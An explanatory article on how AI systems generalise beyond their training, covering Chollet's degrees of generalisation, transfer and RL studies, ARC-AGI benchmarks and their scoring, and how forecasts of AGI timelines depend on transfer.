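# Generalisation and the speed of AI progress toward general intelligence

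## What does it mean for an AI system to generalise?

In artificial intelligence (AI), generalisation is success on cases or tasks that differ from those in a system's training. A spam filter generalises when it catches an advertisement written after its training. The word also covers much broader abilities, up to those of a machine that could learn any job a person can, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasts of AGI often depend on how far systems generalise, because that determines whether developers must train each new ability separately or can get many together.

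The oldest sense of "generalise" comes from statistics. A developer collects examples, each an input with its correct output, and randomly splits them into a training set and a test set. The system adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it does well on the training set. The developer then measures its error on the test set. A system that had only memorised the training examples would score perfectly on them but no better than guesswork on the test set. The generalisation error is the expected error on a new example drawn from the same probability distribution as the originals. The average error on n test examples estimates it, with a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

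All of this assumes that the fresh examples come from P, the training distribution. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the mathematical theories that rest on this assumption and points out that without it no guarantees exist in the general case. Anything outside P is called out of distribution. An out-of-distribution test deliberately draws its examples from a different source. For example, a program that learned to spot skin cancer in one hospital's photographs might be tested on photographs taken with another hospital's cameras.

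### New numbers, new wording, new problems

Arithmetic word problems show how generalisation becomes more demanding. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of problems like "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 7 = 29.

Changing the numbers in a problem is the mildest step. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automates this, replacing the numbers in existing problems while keeping the sequence of operations the same. Someone who can solve the original would barely notice the change. But in earlier tests of this kind, which the paper reviews, language models often made arithmetic errors or wrote invalid steps.

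Rewording a maths problem without changing the arithmetic tests whether a model can still solve it. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 variants, including paraphrases, misspelt versions and versions with irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, solved 98% of the originals and scored about 97% on the paraphrases, under a scoring rule that gave heavier changes more weight. The weaker gpt-4o-mini fell from 89% to 65% when the problems were padded to make them longer. Golsefid also describes a 2024 test on the same 100 problems in which one added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Sensitivity to wording therefore looks more like a weakness of particular models than of language models as a whole.

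A problem is of a new type when the old method no longer solves it. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes two tests of this in competition mathematics. The first makes a small change to a problem that leaves the solution method intact, and the second makes a change that breaks it. A model that has only learned the procedure will pass the first test and then wrongly apply the same procedure in the second. Golsefid found something similar with questions that had an impossible premise, such as Ana giving away 40 of her 36 pencils. Three of the four models flagged the problem only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise carried out the arithmetic. The instructions told them to return a number, which may have encouraged this, but under the same instructions they noticed missing information more than 90% of the time. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

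The largest step in this series is to a new subject, such as chemistry or tax returns. If practice on pencil problems made a model better at chemistry, that would be transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. Showing transfer requires testing the model on chemistry both before and after the practice, since it may already have been good at chemistry.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on copies or close equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark (a standard test) of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but did not change on a related set of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalisation. Olmo 3 scores near chance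 on the detective puzzles, so it may be too weak to show a gain there. Still, the rise on the unseen half shows that items a model has not seen can differ very little from those it was trained on.

### Chollet's degrees, and what the developers knew

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a scale of generalisation that later papers still use. Local generalisation means handling new cases within a familiar task, as Ana does with other numbers. Broad generalisation means handling a category of related tasks, including situations nobody foresaw. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation, which Chollet illustrates with humans, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, across an open-ended range of fields.

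The scale sets a high bar for broad generalisation. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026), a task's difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters withheld from training. The paper still classes levels L0 to L2 as local generalisation, and L3 as only a small step towards broad generalisation.

Chollet also distinguished what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. A chess program of the 1990s played well in positions it had never encountered, but its programmers knew chess and had built that knowledge in. Developer-aware generalisation is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for. It is the stricter standard because developers can prepare a system for the kinds of task they expect. If they know that a test consists of pencil problems, they can generate a million pencil problems, and the score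 will rise even if no test item is among them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's tests, says that unlimited data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises.

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes the same thing in how language models are maintained. According to the book, more than 25,000 people work full time on training data, reviewing failures and writing better answers. It adds that the repaired prompts fail again after small changes, though Golsefid's paraphrase results suggest that the stronger models have largely overcome this problem on simple arithmetic.

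Outsiders can seldom check which tasks developers prepared a model for, because they can't search secret training data. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search it, and they found at least one equivalent of every exercise in MBPP, a widely used programming benchmark. The best standard filter they tried removed only 6.5% of these equivalents.

### How developers make current models

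In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't specifically target arithmetic, but a model will predict the last line of many worked solutions better if it computes the sum than if it recalls similar text. General rules can form in this way, though not steadily. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tracked models through this stage and found that they jumped back and forth between shallow pattern-matching and real generalisation. Its explanation is that the circuits behind each behaviour compete for limited capacity in the network, and the data the model is training on at the time determines which prevails.

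The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only sharpens those learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this on small models trained entirely on arithmetic word problems created for the study. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL made the model's first attempt succeed more often but did not raise the share of problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts, so it only sharpened an existing skill. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise that share, even on problems with 15 to 20.

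They also varied the setting of the story while keeping the structure of the sum. RL could not transfer the skill to the new setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it could at 1%. At least in models this small, RL extended abilities that had begun to form in pretraining but did not create new ones.

In test-time reasoning, a trained model spends computation on the problem in front of it, usually by writing a long chain of steps. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this process in mathematics as a loop of generating candidate paths, scoring them and revising errors. The model can generalise here too, because it may combine familiar steps in an order that no training example contained. Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, gave models shortest-path problems and found that extra computation improved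 results but did not overcome the models' failure on routes longer than those in training. The model's parameters also stay fixed while it reasons, so whatever it works out is lost unless the surrounding software saves it or developers later train on it. Continual learning, the ability to get better at a task through experience after deployment, is therefore a separate problem.

### Doing many tasks and learning new ones

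Definitions of AGI differ in which of these abilities they count. Many are based on performance. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. They assess what a system accomplishes, regardless of how.

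Learning-based definitions focus on how a system handles new tasks. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do, and Chollet has a formula for that efficiency that accounts for prior knowledge and experience. The idea is older than Chollet's work. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Burnell and colleagues quote, described AGI systems as able to learn to solve problems that the systems did not know about when they were built.

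A system can meet the performance definition of AGI without meeting the one based on learning efficiency. A company could gather a million worked examples for each of a thousand occupations and train a model that beats the average worker in all of them. If a new occupation then appeared, the model would need another million examples to learn it, while a human apprentice would pick it up in a few months. This model may well be AGI by OpenAI's definition, but it is not by ARC Prize's. A bright ten-year-old is the reverse case, since the child learns fast but can do almost no paid work.

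*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under the performance-based family but not under the other four, including the skill-acquisition family. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and scores on tests of learning have risen a great deal since, so the results for particular systems are out of date even if the gap between the definitions remains.

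Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed by Scientific American, objects that exams written for people cannot distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues for judging systems by how broadly they perform, without assuming a hidden trait called intelligence. Both views have merit. An employer with a fixed list of tasks can reasonably ignore whether a system learns flexibly or repeats its training data, but the difference starts to matter when the list changes. Burnell and colleagues usefully make this distinction less sharp by including learning as one of their ten faculties.

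### Generalisation as distance

"Generalise" has so many senses that two people can agree on every fact and still argue about whether models do it. One may mean answering a misspelt question correctly, and the other taking up a new profession. The blogger shash42 makes this complaint in *Does "generalization" generalize?*. The post points out that developers can now create training data for a benchmark from a description alone, so keeping the test items secret protects very little. It proposes asking how far from its training a system can still get things right, instead of treating "out of distribution" as a yes-or-no property.

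In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied that idea to 64 programming-contest problems, building test problems at increasing distance from each. They then had a small language model learn from the originals by imitating reference solutions (supervised training), by RL, or by reading the matching original and its solution in its prompt. To control for differences in memorisation, the table shows the supervised and RL versions at the point where each solved about 70% of the originals.

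| Test problem | Before learning | Supervised training | RL | Example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 26% | 69% | 71% | 65% |
| Same problem, other programming language | 24% | 44% | 63% | 57% |
| Same task, new story | 29% | 29% | 43% | 63% |
| Different problem, same family of methods | 24% | 18% | 32% | 17% |
| Unrelated contest problem | 22% | 20% | 34% | 10% |

Supervised training no longer helped once the story changed. The example in the prompt helped almost as much with a new story, but hurt performance once it no longer matched the problem. The gains from RL extended furthest, but they were slightly larger on unrelated problems (12 points) than on problems of the same family (8 points). Some of that gain presumably came from getting better at programming contests in general and had little to do with any particular original problem.

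Distance from the training data can be hard to measure, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that measuring it is impossible for a model whose pretraining data are secret. Ilievski and colleagues list substitutes, such as how low a probability the model assigns to a text, but these measure distance only indirectly.

Problems can differ from the training data in several ways, and a model that handles one kind of difference may fail on another. The models that Tong and colleagues tested did well on maps they had never seen but failed on longer routes. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed two older families of language model through further training. They checked whether success on one out-of-distribution test correlated with success on another, after controlling for performance on familiar data. The correlation was positive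 for some models and negative for others. A good result on reworded problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve longer ones, and even weaker evidence that it can handle a new subject.

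## Why do forecasts of general AI depend on generalisation?

Paid work includes a very large number of kinds of task, from reconciling invoices to calming a frightened patient. Developers can train an AI system on a particular kind of task, or the system can become able to do it by transfer from training on something else. The larger the share that arrives by transfer, the fewer kinds developers have to train for, and the sooner and more cheaply they can build a system that can do nearly all of them. Learning on the job also relies on transfer. A new employee needs only a little practice at each task because so much carries over from what they already know.

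Two people can therefore agree about everything current models can do and still predict dates for AGI that are decades apart. One expects that training models in the next few abilities will also give them most of the remaining ones, while the other expects each ability to need a separate project.

### An invented example

Suppose that all human work divides into 10,000 kinds, that training a model for one kind costs $1 million, and that the industry can train for 500 kinds a year. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. With no transfer between kinds of work, developers need 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 years and $10 billion. If training for each kind also teaches models to do nine others, developers need to train for only 1,000 kinds, which takes two years and $1 billion. In general, if training for each kind also teaches k others, both the time and the cost fall by a factor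 of 1 + k.

The tenfold saving requires that the nine extra kinds never overlap. Suppose instead that each round of training adds nine extra kinds drawn at random from all 10,000, and that developers always train next for something the model can't yet do. When u kinds remain, a round covers about 1 + 9u/10,000 new ones, so early rounds cover almost ten and late rounds little more than one. Covering all 10,000 kinds then takes (10,000 ÷ 9) × ln 10, or about 2,560 rounds.

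Some kinds of work may also gain nothing from training on the others. If that is true of 2,000 of the 10,000, those alone take four years. And the list may grow while developers are working through it.

| Invented case | Kinds trained for | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 10,000 | 20 | $10 billion |
| Nine others with each, no overlap | 1,000 | 2 | $1 billion |
| Nine others with each, drawn at random | about 2,560 | 5.1 | $2.6 billion |
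| Nine others with each, but 2,000 kinds out of reach of transfer | 2,800 | 5.6 | $2.8 billion |
| No transfer, 300 new kinds of work a year | 25,000 | 50 | $25 billion |
| Nine others with each, 300 new kinds of work a year | about 1,060 | 2.1 | $1.1 billion |

Transfer matters most when new kinds of work keep appearing. Without it, adding 300 new kinds a year extends the 20 years to 50, and at 500 a year developers would never finish. With transfer, the same 300 a year add less than two months, provided that AI learns new kinds as readily as old ones. The example also treats each kind of work as either learned or not, whereas real transfer is usually partial, as it was in the programming-contest experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues.

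### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, argued that current models transfer little of what they learn to new tasks. They "generalize dramatically worse than people", he said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models passed very hard tests yet failed in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and then, when the user pointed that out, bring back the first.

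According to Sutskever, companies tend to base their RL tasks on the benchmarks on which they want a new model to do well. If models also generalise poorly, this training raises their scores without improving much else. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

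One reply is that evolution gave people their own pretraining. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and concludes that people have a better way of learning. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because programming may draw on much older abilities, such as language and planning.

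Sutskever doesn't think the gap is permanent, because the human brain shows that better learning is possible. But he doubts that scale will close it, and said that 100 times more scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, the date of AGI depends on a research idea, which nobody can predict by extrapolating a trend.

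### Skills that belong to one workplace

A week later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, presented the same concern as a dilemma for anyone who expects AGI soon. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build RL tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

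Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people. The task depends on how one particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the next task will depend on some other equally specific detail. Nobody would build a training pipeline for each task, but a person can learn it from a few words of correction.

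Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on experts' worked answers to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into software. Millidge sees the need for so much expert material as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that AGI requires.

The spending is weaker evidence than either of them suggests. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime, and would still pay for Excel training if that brought in customers. The spending shows only that buying examples is a quicker way to get those particular skills, not that transfer is absent. The macrophage argument is the stronger of the two, and it doesn't depend on what companies believe. In the invented example, it means that the list of work has far more than 10,000 items and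 changes daily.

Patel still expected AGI within a decade or two. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years.

### A sceptical case that lost its evidence

A more basic doubt in 2024 was whether language models could reason about unfamiliar problems at all. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from the middle of that year, responded to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had extended existing trends to conclude that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The post points out that this extrapolation works only if language models are capable of general reasoning, which it defines as careful step-by-step thinking applied to novel situations. If they aren't, and neither scale nor added tools can make up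 for it, AGI needs at least one more breakthrough, and existing trends are little help in predicting when that will come.

The evidence against them at the time included puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Models did badly on these and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the wording, which suggested that the models had been relying on familiar examples. The post notes that the disguises were a flaw in the test, since some had one object "feast" another and others used strings of random characters that a person could barely follow either.

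Another, less damning explanation for failures on long problems was that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 46% chance (0.95^15) of getting 15 steps in a row right. Such a model might have the right method and only need to become more reliable, which further scaling could plausibly achieve.

Within months OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and it did much better on both the plain and the disguised block puzzles. The post's author added a note saying that this result should make readers significantly more inclined to think language models can reason generally. Eighteen months later, the author wrote that essentially all the sceptical evidence they had found most compelling no longer held for leading models within four months. They still thought that forecasts depended on the question, but were much less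 uncertain about the answer.

Other sceptics held that there had been no real progress. According to the summary in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet told a conference in August 2024 that language models could not scale to AGI and that their apparent gains on weak points came from superficial, brittle fixes. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* similarly says that models start producing nonsense on problems with no close match in their training data. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that could play 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th.

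MuZero illustrates the no-transfer row in the table, since DeepMind trained it afresh for each game, but it is a poor guide to current language models. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed almost all of a set of unfamiliar games when it could use OpenAI's own system for managing its memory, usually in fewer moves than the typical human tester. Whatever preparation OpenAI had given it for games of that type, the claim that there has been no progress is no longer tenable. A narrower claim may still hold, such as the one in Chollet's *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". That could be true of pretraining even if later stages of training and test-time reasoning supplied what it lacked.

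### Could developers train for everything?

Someone who accepts that transfer is weak can still expect AGI soon if developers can afford to train for every kind of work that matters. In the invented example, developers could finish in two years with no transfer at all by training for 5,000 kinds of work a year instead of 500. The total cost would still be $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached ten times that in combined annualised revenue by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026).

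This reply is convincing for widely shared skills, and Patel agrees that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and other common tools. But it fails for skills specific to one workplace. If each of the 10,000 kinds of work took a different form in each of 1,000 workplaces, there would be ten million things to train for, which would cost $10 trillion. RL also needs a way to grade attempts, and *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* objects that software can grade only a few of the intellectual tasks people do.

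In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an anonymous reader suggests considering a company's whole population of AI agents rather than a single model. The agents could notice from customers' complaints that a skill was missing, build the training tasks themselves and update the model. The population might need 1,000 times more data than a person, but it could still learn new jobs faster than people do because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting that data. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

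This would greatly increase the number of kinds of task that developers could train for each year. But it works best where many copies meet the same sort of task, and few would meet one like the biologist's slides. For those, the comment suggests that after enough varied training, an agent might learn to handle a new setting by keeping notes and rereading them. That may well happen, but it would be generalisation, so it can't support the claim that AGI can do without generalisation.

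### Could AI researchers find the missing method?

On another route to AGI, only the final system needs broad ability. Developers train models narrowly to do AI research, and those models then discover how to build a system that learns as people do. The same reader's comment gives an illustrative case in which continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and in a few years AI can write all the code and help to analyse experiments. The remaining 5 to 15 years might then shrink to between one and three, which amounts to research running about five times as fast.

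Patel finds this very implausible. People have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it. He adds that a company close to automating research would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

His first objection confuses having an ability with working out how to build it. Engineers who can't fly design aircraft, and an AI system with fixed parameters could in principle run the experiments that lead to one that keeps learning. The route does need research skill to carry over to questions that nobody has answered. Events in mathematics are encouraging on this point. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. The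 Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though the result still awaited formal validation when Todd wrote in October. By then AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof is either right or wrong and checking it is easier than finding it. A proposed learning method can also be tested, but this may take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and small experiments can mislead. Writing code five times faster would not make the tests run five times faster.

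### Could the economy change first?

Forecasters often care less about generality than about its consequences, and AI may have large consequences without being general. Developers choose which tasks to train for. If a tenth of the kinds of work in the invented example earned half of all wages, developers could train for that tenth first and cover half the value in two years, even with no transfer between kinds of work.

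Revenue partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year in revenue while researchers were still arguing over whether their models could learn on the job. But Patel notes that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so this revenue is at most 1% of their earnings. Todd found no large effects of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026.

Many people attribute that shortfall to the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Patel calls this "cope". He cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and argues that real AGI would do the same. The comparison is fair for AGI but weaker for less capable systems. If a tool can do 80 of the 100 tasks in a job, someone has to reorganise the job around it, which takes time even when the tool works perfectly. Slow adoption and missing abilities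 may both contribute to the shortfall, and the missing abilities are one reason adoption is slow. So the reply holds for large profits and for upheaval in particular occupations, but not for the automation of nearly all work, because the remaining tasks are likely to be the local and changeable ones that are hardest to train for.

### How the forecasts have fared

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

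| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
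| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026, with formal validation still to come |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

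Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but his two clear misses were still underestimates. He attributes them partly to hedging between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also says he overlooked that, on the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

These results are strong evidence against the view that progress would stall. They tell us less about transfer, because scores rise quickly both when one underlying ability is improving (the deep explanation) and when developers work on each test separately (the contingent one). Revenue is better evidence about transfer, since customers bring tasks that developers didn't choose. Revenue also poses a problem for Patel, who expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. If they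 earn that much years earlier and without that progress, built-in skills cover more paid work than he expected.

Chollet also cut his estimate of the wait for AGI from about ten years to about five, then in March 2026 predicted that it would arrive in the early 2030s. His organisation, ARC Prize, had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when it succeeded. It had to give up that expectation by September, after GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves per level as people did. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

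Others went further. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the model a genuine advance but said the key question was how robust its new ability was. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to run into many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world. Running a business is one such task, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing struggles with it alongside the year's leaps in revenue and mathematics.

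## What have the ARC-AGI tests shown about learning new tasks?

The ARC-AGI tests try to measure how well a system learns small, self-contained tasks it has never met, which is narrower than learning to run a business but easier to test. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), and ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By November 2026 the best models scored at least 95% on all three. Whether these models learn as people do depends partly on what their developers had already trained them on. The scores don't account for that earlier training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence does.

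### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to learn a new skill. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

He measures all three quantities against H(S), the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that the training examples don't supply. It equals H(S | T) ÷ H(S), where T is the shortest program that fits the training examples and H(S | T) is the length of the extra code that turns T into a full solution. It is 0 when T also solves the test, and 1 when the training examples are no help. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives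 while learning, as a share of H(S).

Suppose a card game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and a child and a computer program both start with priors of 0.2. The child learns the game from experience of 0.1, while the program needs 1.0, which is as much relevant information as the whole solution contains. Both end up playing equally well, but the child scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and the program scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. If the developers then train the program on a million similar card games, its experience grows and the generalisation difficulty falls towards 0, because what worked in training also works in the test. The program plays better, but its intelligence by this formula goes down.

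The full formula also gives some tasks more weight than others and averages over the courses of training that could lead to the skill. Nobody can calculate it for a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task and companies keep their training data secret. The ARC-AGI tests are designed to control the three quantities instead. They require very little prior knowledge, provide little experience of each task, and use a new rule every time to keep the generalisation difficulty high.

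### Finding a rule from a few examples

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts and no credit for an answer that has even one cell wrong. One real puzzle, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell describe in *PotARCin* (2026), uses grids of three rows and three columns with one grey cell in each row. In the output, each row has a single colour. A simplified version looks like this:

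| | Position of the grey cell (top, middle, bottom row) | Colour of each row in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| Example 2 | left, middle, left | red, yellow, red |
| Test | right, left, middle | ? |

Example 1 fits at least two rules. The colour could depend on where the grey cell is, or the top row could always be green, the middle one yellow and the bottom one red. Example 2 has a red top row, so only the first rule fits both examples. The answer to the test is green, red, yellow.

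The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. This includes counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of a public set.

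Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as developers made them far larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, which cost about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize suggested that earlier models could only retrieve and apply stored procedures, whereas o3 could search for a new combination of procedures by writing out and evaluating chains of reasoning.

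OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Both scores were far above GPT-4o's 5%. ARC Prize also found that models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, which suggests that the reasoning was essential and that familiarity with the puzzles was not enough.

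ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but requires longer chains of reasoning. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps, so a program could solve many of them by trying combinations of simple operations until one fitted. People need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though the average tester solved 60% of them. The released version of o3 scored under 3%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, and in July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

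ARC Prize doubts that all of this gain came from better learning, because developers can prepare a model for a secret test by training it on similar tasks. For these puzzles, the model can even create its own practice material by inventing and solving millions of similar ones while a program checks the answers. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives one piece of evidence that models know the format well. The test presents colours as numbers without explaining the code, yet Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The model may have learned this from the public puzzles rather than through deliberate practice, but either way the test was no longer new to it.

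### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games don't use words, numbers or familiar symbols.

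One public game, cd82, has a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips or pours the paint. To win, a player has to realise that the container's direction determines where the paint goes, then turn it and pour until the picture matches the target.

To keep the games different, ARC Prize checked whether a single program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The private games also share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

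Leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout. In a third game, ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second because it kept using that theory.

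### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. An action is a move in the game, so thinking is free. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the player's number of actions:

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but the printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows 132%.)

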